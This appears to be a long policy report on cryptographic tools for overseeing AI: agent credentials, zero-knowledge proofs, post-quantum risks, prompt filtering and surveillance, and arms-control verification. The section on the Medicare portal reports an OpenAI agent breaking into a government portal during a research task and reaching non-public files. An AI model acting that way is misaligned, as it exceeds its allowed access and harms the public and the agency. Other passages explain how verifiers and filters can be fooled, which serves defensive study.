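The first three organisations receive f(1) = 50, f(2) = 64 and f(3) = 84, and the other two receive f(4) and f(5). Three points determine a quadratic curve, so any three organisations can recover the key. The first three compute the key as 3 × 50 − 3 × 64 + 84 = 42. With arithmetic modulo a large prime, two organisations together learn nothing about the key, because a quadratic curve can pass through their two points and any starting value.

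To decrypt one record, each organisation can use its share of the key to compute part of the decryption, and combining the parts reveals only that record. The organisations shouldn't reassemble the key itself, because whoever held it could unmask every customer. They can also create the shares jointly at the start, so that nobody ever holds the whole key.

Cryptographers have worked on such schemes since at least 2001, when Jan Camenisch and Anna Lysyanskaya published an anonymous credential system with "optional anonymity revocation." *Achieving Flexible and Secure Authentication with Strong Privacy in Decentralized Networks* (2025) cites their system and a 2022 design for auditable credentials. Conditional unmasking would also answer the objection Moro describes, that regulators want to be able to find a holder after a dispute.

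The difficult part is choosing the organisations and the rules. If three of them answer to the same government, splitting the key gives little protection against that government. If they take months to agree, the owner may have moved its money or destroyed the evidence by then. The organisations would need written rules on what counts as harm and who may ask for a record to be opened, and they would need to publish how many records they open.

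### Lent, sold and stolen credentials

Identity wallets discourage people from lending their credentials by tying each one to a chip in the holder's phone. This works less well for agents, because the owner is supposed to authorise software that runs somewhere else. A firm could sign a mandate for a stranger's agent, and the proof would be as valid as one for its own agent. The credential shows who accepted responsibility for the agent, which may not be who controls it.

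That is often enough, since a firm that sells mandates will have to answer for what the buyers do. But the threat doesn't deter a seller with nothing to lose. A criminal could pay a bankrupt firm for its mandates, and the key holders would then unmask a firm that couldn't compensate anyone. With the insurance requirement, victims could still claim from the insurer, which has a reason to refuse customers who look like fronts. Many policies exclude deliberate crimes, so the licence would have to require cover that pays victims even in those cases.

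A thief who takes over the agent and gets only its key can spend at most what remains of the $5,000, and the mandate expires within 30 days. A thief who breaks into the firm's wallet can sign new mandates until the authority revokes the licence. Unmasking would then lead investigators to a victim, so they should treat the name as the start of an inquiry and not as proof of guilt.

An agent can also exceed its mandate without any theft. Spending limits are fairly easy to enforce because the provider can refuse a sale, but timing can cause errors. If two requests for $3,000 arrive at the same moment under a $5,000 limit, and the system checks both before recording either, both pass. *Provable Authority* cites work by Lan and colleagues on failures of this type in Google's protocol. The paper's own design reserves the money before issuing a single-use permission for the purchase.

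Limits on an agent's purpose are much harder to enforce. If the mandate allows only protein research, the provider can't tell whether the agent is complying without looking at the work or asking for attestation of the software. The credential doesn't make the agent obey the limit, but it proves that the owner set it, which could matter in court afterwards.

### The Medicare portal

A credential has no effect on an agent that never has to show one. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare Statistics Portal, a website with data on Australia's public health insurance. Health Tech World's *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal* (2026) reports that the agent was working on a health research task. Coker's *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (2026) reports that it reached public and non-public files.

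Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Guardian and others, explains that the agent sent commands through a part of the site that anyone can use to request reports, and the server carried them out. The agent didn't use a private account or password. It reached four government systems.

Most of the 84 days before Australia learned of the breach passed without OpenAI knowing either:

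| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 18 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| Mid-August | OpenAI finds the activity while reviewing old training and evaluation records |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Someone at the agency reads the email |
| 15 September | The agency informs Australia's cyber intelligence service |
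| 22 September | The agency first contacts OpenAI for details |

A credential check would probably not have prevented the breach. The portal publishes statistics for anyone to read, so there was no reason to require a licence from visitors. If one had been required, OpenAI could have provided it, since it is a real company that can pay for damage. A mandate to read public statistics would also have been valid. The agent exploited a flaw in the server, and checking credentials would not have fixed that flaw.

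An identifier attached to the agent's requests could have shown anyone who found the strange instructions in the portal's records that an agent sent them and how to reach its owner. But the Australian government learned of the breach from OpenAI, so there is little sign that anyone was looking. OpenAI took about two months to notice what its agent had done, and almost four more weeks to report it. Live monitoring of the agent would have addressed the first delay, and a legal deadline for reporting would have addressed the second. An official contact point for such reports might also have saved Services Australia a few days.

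Credentials would have been more useful if the agent's owner had been unknown. The portal's records might then have contained only the network address of a rented server. If the company renting out the server had required a credential, it would have had the owner's encrypted registration number, which the key holders could have decrypted. Checking credentials when an agent rents computing can therefore help trace harm on websites that don't check anything. It is also better than checking them on a public statistics page, where every human visitor might have to prove something too. It would not help against an agent that runs on stolen machines, or on servers in a country whose providers don't require credentials.

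## Could the proofs and signatures be forged?

A credential, an attestation or a zero-knowledge proof is useful only if nobody can produce a valid one for a false claim. A forger could succeed if the program that turns a computation into equations contains an error, if the proof system has a design flaw, or if someone learns to solve the mathematical problem that the scheme relies on being too hard. Programmers can often fix a faulty program quickly once they know about the error. A broken mathematical assumption is harder to fix because the affected keys may be in chips that nobody can change.

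### A missing equation

Cryptographers call a proof system sound if a prover can't get a false statement accepted. In practice, soundness often fails because a programmer left out an equation.

To prove that 1,924 ÷ 100 rounds down to 19, as in the earlier example, the prover shows that 1,924 = 19 × 100 + 24 and that the remainder is between 0 and 99. If the programmer forgot to check the remainder's range, the prover could claim that the answer is 5, because 1,924 = 5 × 100 + 1,424. The remaining equations still hold, so the verifier accepts a wrong result. Ordinary testing easily misses this error because honest proofs still pass.

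In 2024, Chaliasos and colleagues collected 141 known vulnerabilities in proof software. Nearly all the errors in the equations were missing or insufficient checks. A zkVM lowers the risk for most programmers because specialists write one set of equations that serves every program, but an error in those equations affects every program.

### Predictable challenges

Most proof systems replace the verifier's random numbers with hashes, a technique called the Fiat-Shamir method. The usual argument for its security treats the hash function as truly random, although it is a fixed public procedure.

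In 2025, Khovratovich, Rothblum and Soukhanov showed that this argument can fail for a standard type of proof system. Whichever hash function the system uses, an attacker can write a program for which the system accepts a proof of a false result. The attacker can even make that program behave exactly like a harmless one. The attack needs a specially built program, so it does not let an attacker forge proofs about ordinary software that somebody else wrote.

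The result matters because most provers for large AI models belong to the same broad family, according to Xia and colleagues. A regulator should therefore read the program before accepting proofs about it, since testing its behavior would not reveal the trick.

Design flaws can also go unnoticed for years. The cryptocurrency Zcash launched in 2016 with a flaw in its proof system that would have let anyone who spotted it create counterfeit coins. One of Zcash's cryptographers found the flaw in 2018, and the developers quietly fixed it. They saw no sign that anyone had exploited it, but because the proofs hid the payments, they could not simply search the records for false ones.

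### Evidence from blockchains

Blockchains are the best test of these systems so far, because a forged proof there can create or steal money. In December 2025, the Ethereum Foundation reported that zkVMs could prove 99% of the Ethereum blockchain's blocks (batches of transactions) in under ten seconds on its target hardware. Typical proving times had fallen from 16 minutes to 16 seconds, and costs had fallen by a factor of 45.

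With the speed problem largely solved, the foundation set public soundness targets of 100 bits of security by the end of May 2026 and 128 bits by the end of the year. These figures describe how hard it is to forge a proof by trial and error. With the Fiat-Shamir method, a cheat can keep altering a false proof until the hash gives a challenge that lets it pass. At 100 bits, this takes about 2^100 attempts, or 40 million years on a machine making 10^15 attempts a second. At 80 bits, it takes 38 years on one such machine, or two weeks on a thousand.

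The foundation wanted teams to reach the targets with proved mathematics. Some systems had relied on unproved conjectures to keep their proofs small, and researchers disproved the strongest of these conjectures in 2025. A regulator could set the same targets for AI provers.

Formal verification guards against missing equations. Programmers write a mathematical proof that the equations allow only correct results, and a computer checks every step. The Ethereum Foundation funds this work for zkVMs. The effort is worthwhile for a program that regulators will use for years, but someone still has to confirm that the definition of "correct" matches the rule.

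A regulator could also demand proofs from several systems built by different teams, so that a provider would have to exploit a fault in every system to cheat. This protection is weaker if the systems share code. Checking one reply in a thousand with three provers as fast as FlashProve would add 22% to 28% to a provider's GPU time.

zkVMs have worked reliably under attack on blockchains, but AI provers use different equations and have had much less scrutiny. The incentives also differ. People who report a fault in a blockchain can earn large rewards, and a theft of coins is often visible. An AI developer that found a fault in its regulator's system could exploit it for years without anyone losing money, so the regulator would have to pay outsiders to look for faults.

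### What a quantum computer would break

In the Schnorr example, the holder keeps the number 7 secret and publishes 13, the remainder when 2^7 is divided by 23. With large enough numbers, or points on an elliptic curve, there is no known practical way for ordinary computers to recover the secret value from the public one. A large quantum computer could do so with a method that Peter Shor published in 1994. The same method would also break RSA, an older system for signatures and encryption. No such computer exists, and building one could take years, according to *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026).

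Nobody knows a comparable shortcut for hash functions. A quantum computer could find an input that produces a given 256-bit hash in about 2^128 steps instead of 2^256, but that is still far too many to be practical.

| Tool | What its security relies on | With a large quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle trees and salted hashes | Hash functions | Should stay secure |
| Hash-based zero-knowledge proofs | Hash functions | Should stay secure |
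| Elliptic-curve zero-knowledge proofs | Elliptic curves | A prover could prove false statements |
| Most attestation reports | Elliptic curves or RSA | An outsider could forge them |
| Credentials signed with ECDSA or BBS | Elliptic curves | An outsider could forge them |

Xia and colleagues call hash-based proofs only "plausibly post-quantum" because no one has proved that hash functions will stay secure. A hash-based proof also can't make up for a weak signature in the statement it proves. Google's Longfellow, for example, proves that a document has a valid ECDSA signature. Someone who could forge that signature could sign a false licence in the government's name and then make a valid proof about it.

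### Old proofs and old secrets

Suppose a developer uses elliptic curves in 2027 to prove that a training run stayed below a compute threshold, and a quantum computer breaks elliptic curves in 2035. If the regulator checked the proof in 2027, the proof is still good evidence, because nobody could have forged it then. But the regulator has to show it received the proof in 2027, since a forger in 2036 could make a new one and backdate it. Publishing the proof's hash in 2027 is enough, because the hash function should still be secure.

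With encryption, by contrast, a spy can record a model's encrypted weights on their way to a confidential virtual machine in 2027 and decrypt them in 2035. Protection inside the chip doesn't prevent this, because the spy copies the data before it reaches the chip. The weights may be worthless by then, but a user's medical questions may still be sensitive. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* on a US National Security Agency (NSA) warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later.

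Anonymous credentials for agents could fail in the same way. In the GPU rental example, the provider stores the owner's encrypted registration number, which any three of five organisations can open together. Anyone who breaks the encryption could read every stored number without those organisations. Pseudonyms based on the Schnorr formula are also at risk. An attacker who sees the pseudonym 13 at a service whose name hashes to 2 could recover the seed, 7, and then compute the holder's pseudonyms at every other service. Designers can avoid both problems by using post-quantum encryption for the number and a hash function for the pseudonyms, although proofs about the pseudonyms may then take longer.

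Encryption therefore needs replacing first, because the harm begins when someone records the data. Signatures only need replacing before forgery becomes possible, and until December 2026 that seemed a long way off.

### The lattice results

NIST's main replacements for elliptic curves are ML-KEM, for agreeing on encryption keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Both rely on lattices, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, where it is very hard to find the grid point nearest to a given position. To save space, the standards use structured lattices, which repeat the same pattern in blocks.

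On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm, found by an unreleased AI model, that exploits this structure. Anthropic had shared the results two weeks earlier with members of the Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of experts. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) concludes that the attack is no practical threat to the standards at present. Breaking even their smallest versions this way would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, vastly more than older attacks need.

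As the blocks get larger, the attack becomes harder much more slowly than cryptographers had expected. The stronger versions of ML-KEM and ML-DSA add blocks rather than enlarge them, so the result doesn't directly undermine those versions. Anthropic found no better attacks on unstructured lattices, and none on either type for ordinary computers. But the panel expects improvements to the quantum attack soon, and Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics behind the two standards over the long term, according to Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*.

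The panel advises choosing the highest security level an application can support, combining schemes that rely on different mathematics, and making each scheme replaceable. This is easy in software but harder in a chip that may run for ten years with a key fixed at the factory. An ML-DSA key is a reasonable choice today, but the manufacturer should leave room for a second method. For checking firmware, the second method could be a hash-based signature, which NIST standardised in 2024. These signatures take up roughly 8 to 50 kilobytes and are slow to make, but a chip rarely has to check one.

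### A weakness nobody has named

On 2 December, the NSA and two other US government offices announced that AI companies had privately reported discoveries affecting some cryptographic systems already in use. The offices saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but called for a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. Eight companies supported the call in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

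On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it had assessed the results Anthropic reported and remained confident in its post-quantum standards. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST's statement seems to cover only the published lattice work. Two days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said jointly that they had separately found the unpublished weaknesses, and that these do not affect the new standards either. The companies will move their own systems to post-quantum cryptography by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

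Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected methods. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are broken or much weaker than expected, and that the attack probably runs on ordinary computers. The NSA told operators to look for 256-bit curves, including the widely used P-256, and for pairing-based cryptography, which mostly uses curves of similar strength. It did not flag RSA or the larger curve P-384.

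Garrett (2026) suggests a more innocent explanation in *What do we do with keys?*. The NSA may not want to encourage anything weaker than necessary, and if it knows of no software that supports P-256 but not P-384, it had no reason to make an exception for P-256. But he notes that the makers of Chrome and Firefox have announced that they are moving away from P-256. Valsorda's interpretation seems more likely than not, although nobody has confirmed it or published what resources an attack would need.

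If he is right, some systems would be affected more than others. Intel's attestation relies on P-256, as do the secure chips in most phones, which sign for identity wallets. AMD's and Nvidia's chips sign their reports with P-384. BBS credentials usually use a pairing-friendly curve, so replacing ECDSA with BBS might not help. Many elliptic-curve proof systems use similar curves, but hash-based proofs would be unaffected.

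### Keys fixed in hardware

A chip is harder to change than some of the cryptography around it, such as WhatsApp's copy of AMD's public root key, which an app update could replace. Trusted platform modules are small security chips that store keys in computers. Garrett writes that most of those more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA. Switching from P-256 to RSA is possible, but RSA signs much more slowly.

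He also points out that a weak key in a hardware module may still be worth keeping. He estimates that extracting a key from such a module costs tens of thousands of dollars at most, so if breaking P-256 costs more than that, extraction is the cheaper attack. But vendors should replace their root keys, which certify other keys, first. If breaking a key cost $10 million, nobody would pay that to impersonate a single GPU, but a state might pay it for a vendor's root key, because it could then certify as many nonexistent chips as it liked.

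A firmware update might fix some chips. An AMD processor derives its signing key from a secret number fused into the chip, and new firmware could in principle derive a key for a different signature method from the same number. But the chip has to check that the update is genuine, using a public key that is usually fixed at the factory. A forger who could fake the signature on an update could load their own firmware and steal the secret number.

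Valsorda warns that even a successful update achieves little if the verifier still accepts the old signatures, because a forger would use those. At some point a regulator has to either reject every chip that can't be updated, including those of honest owners, or fall back on cameras and inspections for those chips. The NSA advises identifying equipment that operators can't patch and making plans for it first. From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant methods, and the NSA warns that buyers who ignore this may face "costly hardware replacement".

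The deadlines for everyone else are moving earlier. EconoTimes' *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (2026) reports that in October 2026, NIST planned to disallow quantum-vulnerable public-key methods after 2035, with earlier federal milestones in 2030 for agreeing on keys and 2031 for signatures. Soghoian reports that NIST will soon publish a faster timetable.

This matters for the proposed chips that would enforce permits or compute limits. Ansari cites an estimate that they would come into wide use between mid-2032 and early 2035 if work began in January 2027. Chips designed around elliptic curves would therefore arrive just as NIST was withdrawing its approval of that cryptography. Their permits would also be easy to forge once elliptic curves were broken. Each chip stores the licensing authority's public key, and anyone who could compute the private key from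 it could license smuggled chips. Designers can still avoid this by having the chip require two signatures on each permit, one of them hash-based.

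## Do these tools prevent surveillance or only move it?

The public could still be surveilled even if nobody could forge the proofs. People's privacy also depends on who handles their data, what happens when a filter flags something, and who can change the rules.

### One rule, three regimes

Suppose a rule forbids AI services to help with a listed dangerous task, such as making a nerve agent. Under full logging, the provider records every prompt and reply, and the regulator searches the records. In an attested private service, prompts stay encrypted until they reach a TEE, where a filter screens them before the model answers. With zero-knowledge proofs, the provider runs the filter on its ordinary servers and proves that each prompt it answered passed the filter it had committed to.

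| Who | Full logging | Filter in an attested private service | Zero-knowledge proof that the filter ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Every prompt and reply, and whose they are | Accounts, and the time and size of each request | Every prompt and reply, and whose they are |
| Regulator | Anything it looks up in the records | Which software and filter are running | That the filter passed the prompts, and how many there were |
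| Chip vendor | Nothing about the requests | Which chips someone checked and when, if the vendor verifies the reports | Nothing about the requests |
| Outsider watching the network | Time and size of encrypted messages | Time and size of encrypted messages | Time and size of encrypted messages |
| Thief who copies the provider's files | The whole archive | Accounts and times | Whatever the provider kept |

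A zero-knowledge proof hides the prompts from the regulator but not from the provider, which needs them to make the proof. Users therefore get no more privacy from the provider than they do with an ordinary chatbot. The provider could make the proofs inside a TEE to hide the prompts from itself too. Someone who broke the chip's protection could then read the prompts, but still couldn't fake the filter's result.

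Proving that a filter ran takes much less computation than proving a whole reply. FlashProve handles about 110 tokens a second for a model that uses 17 billion parameters per token. If the work shrinks in proportion, it would handle about 1,900 tokens a second for a filter with one billion parameters, so a 500-token prompt would take about a quarter of a second.

Full logging has safety advantages. Abelson, Anderson and colleagues point out in *Bugs in our pockets* (2024) that a company that scans content on its own servers can compare many accounts at once, which makes detection more reliable. A filter that examines one request at a time could miss someone who splits a dangerous task into twenty harmless-looking questions. Logs also let investigators search old requests when they learn of a new danger.

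Both private regimes are weak at enforcing rules that the user wants to evade. A phone that checks a service's attestation protects a user who wants privacy, but a customer who wants help making a nerve agent won't report a missing filter. The regulator would have to send test requests from ordinary-looking accounts to see whether the service refuses them.

### When the filter raises an alarm

Suppose a service handles a billion requests a day, of which 1,000 are dangerous. A filter that catches 95% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would raise

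- 950 correct alarms, and
- about 1,000,000 false ones.

Only about one flagged request in a thousand would be dangerous. Gloria Z suggests sending flagged content to a second private system, which would decide under its own privacy rules. If this system had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 900 correct alarms and 1,000 false ones would remain. But both systems would probably wrongly flag the same questions from toxicologists and crime writers. Abelson and colleagues describe a similar problem with Europol's list of some 5,000 words linked to drugs and guns. A scanner that reported everyone who used enough of these words would flag journalists, novelists and hunters.

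The harm from a false alarm depends on what the service does next. If it only refuses to answer, a chemistry student goes without an answer, but nobody reads the question. Sending every alarm to a human reviewer would let strangers read a million innocent prompts a day.

Hiding the prompt from the reviewer doesn't solve this. Levy and Robinson (2022) explain in *Thoughts on child safety on commodity platforms* that British police need the content itself to start an investigation from an online tip. They doubt a judge would accept an algorithm's estimate that someone is probably an offender. A report would therefore be of little use to the police unless it included the prompt, which would expose the user.

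One compromise is to keep reports unreadable until a user has set off several alarms. *Robust, privacy-preserving, transparent, and auditable on-device blocklisting* (2023) describes an earlier design in which the server receives every report but can decrypt them only after a set number of violations. At the error rate above, someone who sends 1,000 harmless requests a month sets off one false alarm on average. If the errors were random, about 370,000 of 100 million such users would have five or more false alarms in a month, but only about 11 would have ten or more.

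Waiting for the tenth alarm reduces safety only slightly if the filter refuses each request immediately. But false alarms would not be spread randomly among users, and a toxicologist might trigger ten in an afternoon. A criminal could also open a new account after every ninth alarm. To prevent that, the service would need to recognise returning users, which creates a demand for credentials.

### What leaks when the content is hidden

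Encryption hides what people ask, but not when or how much they ask. A competitor who watches a law firm's internet connection might notice thousands of AI requests on the weekend before a merger. Gloria Z warns that someone who compares the timing of known requests with a machine's traffic may be able to identify users.

Credentials can leak in the same way. Suppose 200 laboratories each hold an unlinkable credential that lets them ask about dangerous pathogens. Three of them renew it, and a minute later the provider receives a request with a newly renewed credential from a network address in Belgium, where only one of the three is located. If the issuer and the provider compare records, they can work out who probably asked, even though the cryptography worked correctly.

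Wallets could avoid this by renewing every credential at the same hour and sending requests through a relay that hides the address. Services could also pad replies to a standard length and send them on a fixed schedule, but this would use more bandwidth and make people wait. Levy and Robinson point out that hiding metadata also reduces safety, because services that do so are less likely to notice illegal patterns of behaviour.

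Hardware checks can themselves leak information. Processors have counters that record how many operations of each type they perform, and a regulator could compare these counts with the declared work. But the CounterSEVeillance attacks have used such counters to recover secrets from protected virtual machines, as Gloria Z notes. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already reports how busy GPUs are.

### A new rule by update

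The political objection to all these tools is that cryptography limits what a check reveals, but not which checks a government demands. Suppose a government adds "organising a strike" to its list of dangerous tasks. In an attested service, the provider installs a new filter and the regulator approves its measurement. With zero-knowledge proofs, the provider commits to the new filter and continues as before. Prompts remain just as private, but the service now refuses to help people organise strikes, or reports them.

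Outsiders might not notice the change. A government has a good reason to keep parts of the list secret, since a detailed description of a dangerous task could help someone carry it out. But if the public sees only a hash of the list, it can't tell an entry about nerve agents from one about labor strikes.

A credential that every service requires gives its issuer similar power. An authority that declines to renew a firm's licence can stop the firm from renting computing anywhere the next day. Unlinkability doesn't prevent this, because the authority knows which firm it is refusing even if it can't see how the firm uses its licence.

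### Scanning messages on people's phones

The closest precedent is the dispute over client-side scanning. With end-to-end encryption, only the sender and the recipient can read a message, so the company that carries it can't check for images of child sexual abuse. Client-side scanning moves the check to the phone, before encryption. The phone computes a perceptual hash, which changes little when someone resizes a picture, and compares it with hashes of known abuse images. If it matches one, the system can alert the company or the police.

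Apple announced a system of this type in August 2021, combining the scan with cryptography meant to keep other pictures private. Researchers soon found ways to fool the hash function, and privacy groups protested. Apple dropped the plan and said in 2023 that it could not build the system "without ultimately imperiling the security and privacy of our users", according to *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024).

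Supporters of scanning point to the scale of child sexual abuse. Levy and Robinson cite an estimate that 550,000 to 850,000 people in the UK pose some degree of sexual risk to children. They argue that scanning content is the most effective way to find some types of abuse, and that the alternatives are more intrusive. Police who receive only a vague tip may have to search a home, follow a suspect or hack a phone. Relying on hacking also creates a market for undisclosed security flaws, which makes everyone's phone less safe. The Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) credits voluntary scanning by companies with helping to identify and rescue victims.

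Abelson and thirteen co-authors reply that a scanner on a phone can reach notes and photos the owner never meant to send. Only policy limits it to abuse images, and a software update could extend it to text or speech. Their example is Green Dam, a program China ordered onto new computers in 2009. Its makers advertised it as a pornography filter, but it also searched for and reported terms such as "Falun Gong", the name of a banned religious movement. A bug let any website a user visited take over the computer. *Outside Looking In* (2022) adds that governments elsewhere could exploit a scanner built for one country's laws.

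The European Union has argued about this since 2022, when the European Commission proposed making companies detect abuse material. In November 2025, member states agreed to drop compulsory scanning and the scanning of end-to-end encrypted messages (Euronews, 2025). A year later, *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung* (Reuter, 2026) described a leaked proposal from the Irish presidency of the Council to remove the explicit safeguard for encryption from the rules on voluntary scanning. The German Bar Association says this could allow scanning on people's devices. Negotiators planned to finish on 8 December 2026.

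By 1 December, 594 researchers had signed an open letter against scanning everyone's messages. They warn that an error rate of a few per cent would expose the data of millions of people, according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026). They support the European Parliament's position that companies should examine only the messages of suspects whom a judicial authority has identified.

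The history supports the critics' fear that governments will reopen limits they have agreed to. But it also shows that opponents can hold off compulsory scanning for years, so expansion isn't inevitable.

The precedent only partly fits AI services. A filter on a provider's server screens requests that people choose to send to a company, which is less intrusive than searching their phones. But Abelson and colleagues judge scanning by whether people are meant to treat the system as a private space, wherever the machine is. By that test, filtering requests to a private AI service is comparable to scanning a phone. Enforcing a rule on models that people run at home would require literal client-side scanning.

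The Parliament's compromise would also work poorly for AI prompts. Police can often identify a suspect before they ask for that person's messages, but a filter meant to stop a user's first request for a nerve agent has to screen everyone. A filter that refuses such requests without reporting them would be easier to defend, because it can screen everyone without giving anyone's prompts to the police.

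### Making the rule harder to change

A public log of software versions, like the one Cloudflare keeps for WhatsApp, would show that a filter had changed, but not what had changed in a secret list. *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching* (Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer, 2023) studies how the public could check a scanning system without seeing its list. One option is for the provider to prove that a particular lawful picture is not on the list, using the neighbouring pairs from credential revocation.

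This doesn't work if the filter is an AI model, because there is no list to search. A civil liberties group could instead publish 10,000 lawful prompts about politics, religion and sex, and the provider could prove after every update that the filter still lets them through. But a government could target a subject the group had not thought of.

Requiring several signatures would make secret changes harder. The service might accept a new filter only if three of five organisations, including a court and a civil liberties group, had signed it. However, Abelson and colleagues describe a way to fool reviewers of an image list. Someone alters an abuse image so that its hash also matches another picture, such as a photo of the Tiananmen protests. The reviewers see only the abuse image and approve it for the list. An AI filter can have similar hidden triggers.

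The signature requirement also has to cover the software that checks the signatures. French and Dutch police gained control of the update server for Encrochat, a chat app used by drug dealers, and sent out a doctored version of the app. To prevent a similar attack, users' apps would have to reject any version of the service that lacked the required signatures.

Expiry dates force governments to defend a rule again. The EU's temporary permission for voluntary scanning began in August 2021, and legislators extended it in 2024. Parliament rejected another extension in March 2026, and the permission lapsed on 3 April. In July, the EU revived it until April 2028 but exempted end-to-end encrypted services (Bertuzzi and Genovese, 2026, *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028*). The expiry date gave opponents a chance to win an important exemption, but it didn't end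 the scheme. The Council and the Commission now want to make voluntary scanning permanent.

An AI filter's approval could also expire, but someone has to decide what happens when it does. If the service shuts down, its users will press for renewal whatever the list contains. If the service continues without a filter, the public loses the protection. Returning to the original, shorter list would be a better default.

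Size thresholds can exempt ordinary people from rules on computing. A home computer that performs 10^14 operations a second would need about 3,200 years to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. But governments may lower the threshold as small models become more capable, and a threshold can't exempt ordinary people from the rule on dangerous tasks, since anyone can break that rule with a single prompt.

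A capacity limit might work better there. Abelson and colleagues mention that the wiretapping systems in mobile networks support only a limited number of taps. The hardware that decrypts flagged prompts could similarly be built to decrypt at most 500 a month. A government could still abuse it against a few hundred people, but would have to replace the hardware to read everyone's prompts.

Having more than one issuer would weaken the gatekeeper's power, because a firm that one issuer refused could apply to another. But bad actors could also look for the least careful issuer, and a firm with credentials from two issuers could appear as two customers unless the issuers compared records or gave it the same secret seed. Several issuers also give little protection if one government can order them all to refuse the same person.

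Finally, the public could demand attestation from governments, as Gloria Z suggests. For example, a police force that uses AI to search seized messages could run it in a TEE. The software would be published, and it would open a file only when a judge has signed a warrant and would log each search. Harack suggests a related use, in which a state shows that its civilian computing is not serving military purposes.

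It is again hard to confirm that the tools cover every computer the police use, since the police could run an unrestricted program on another machine. A regulator can threaten a company with fines or closure if it refuses an inspection, but only courts, parliaments and voters can put similar pressure on a government.

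## Would states accept verification that they cannot inspect?

A government can order a company on its own territory to install a checking device, and a court can settle any dispute about it, but nobody can order a rival state to install one. Each government has to decide for itself whether to trust the equipment. The inspected state needs to believe that the device leaks nothing beyond the agreed result, and the inspecting state needs to believe that the result is accurate even though the inspected state guards the building where the device is kept.

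In arms control, "certification" is the inspected state's approval of a device, and "authentication" is the inspecting state's approval. Getting both is hard because whoever handles the device last could have altered it.

The American cryptographer Gustavus Simmons encountered this problem in 1978. The United States was considering a way to let the Soviet Union check how many missiles stood in a field of 1,000 silos, without revealing which silos held them. The messages from the silos would carry digital signatures that the United States could not forge. Simmons noticed that the signatures could also carry hidden data. Ten hidden bits are enough to identify one silo in a thousand, since 2^10 is 1,024, so the Soviet Union could have used the scheme to learn which silos to target.

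Remote attestation has the same weakness. In many signature methods the signer picks a random number, so one report has many valid signatures. A rigged chip could try random numbers until the last eight bits of the signature match eight bits of a secret. This takes about 256 attempts, and the signature passes every check. After 32 reports the chip has leaked a 256-bit encryption key. Designers can close this channel by choosing a method that allows only one valid signature per message, but they would also have to prevent leaks through timing, radio signals and power use.

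### What arms controllers built

To confirm that a sealed container holds a nuclear warhead, inspectors have to measure its contents, but a detailed measurement would reveal how the warhead works. The usual solution is an information barrier, which is a detector and a simple computer in a closed box. The box measures the object, keeps the data inside and shows only a green or red light.

From 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked in the Trilateral Initiative on a way for the agency to confirm that plutonium from dismantled weapons stayed out of new ones. A prototype built in Russia checked whether a container held plutonium, whether it held more than 2 kilograms, and whether the mix of isotopes was typical of weapons. The partners also drafted a model legal agreement. Russian engineers demonstrated the prototype in 2009, but neither government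 put the system into use.

Britain and Norway began a similar project in 2007. In a 2009 exercise they swapped roles, with Norway playing a nuclear-armed country and Britain sending the inspectors. A radioactive cobalt source stood in for the plutonium. The two countries built an information barrier together and showed that inspectors could follow a mock weapon through dismantlement without learning its secrets. They did not fully solve authentication, because the host keeps the equipment between visits.

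In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, Glaser, Barak and Goldston (2014) proposed a way to verify warheads without a computer. The inspectors shine neutrons through a warhead they already accept as genuine and through the object they want to check. Detectors behind each one contain a gel in which passing neutrons form bubbles. The host secretly puts some bubbles into the detectors beforehand.

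Suppose a genuine warhead would produce 3,000 bubbles at one position, and the two sides have agreed on a total of 5,000. The host preloads the detector there with 2,000. If the second object is also genuine, every detector ends up with about 5,000 bubbles whatever the warhead looks like inside, so the inspectors learn nothing about its design. If the object is a fake that lets 3,600 neutrons through, the total at that position is 5,600, which exceeds the agreed figure by more than eight times the usual random variation.

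A cheating host could preload 1,400 bubbles to make the fake give the expected total, so the inspectors choose at random which set of detectors goes behind which object. If the set with 1,400 bubbles ends up behind the genuine warhead, the total will be 4,400 instead. The host therefore has a one in two chance of being caught in each round, and about a 97% chance over five rounds.

Philippe and colleagues (2016) built a version at Princeton. It could distinguish between different arrangements of steel and aluminium cubes, and it revealed nothing about their layout when the arrangements matched. Nobody has used the method on a real warhead under a treaty. The method also depends on the first warhead being genuine, which inspectors might ensure by picking one at random from a deployed missile.

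| Method | What inspectors learn | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Neutron measurements outside closed missile canisters | Whether the missile is a permitted or a banned type | Used under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles |
| Neutron detectors under New START | Whether an object declared non-nuclear really is | Part of the treaty until it expired in February 2026 |
| Trilateral Initiative | Whether a container holds enough weapons plutonium | Prototype only |
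| UK–Norway project | Whether a container holds the agreed radioactive source | Exercises only |
| Zero-knowledge comparison | Whether two objects match | Laboratory demonstration only |

States adopted crude verification methods that inspectors on both sides could understand completely. More refined methods were adopted less often, mainly because Washington and Moscow never agreed on limits that needed them. This history is therefore weak evidence about whether states would reject such methods if they badly wanted a deal.

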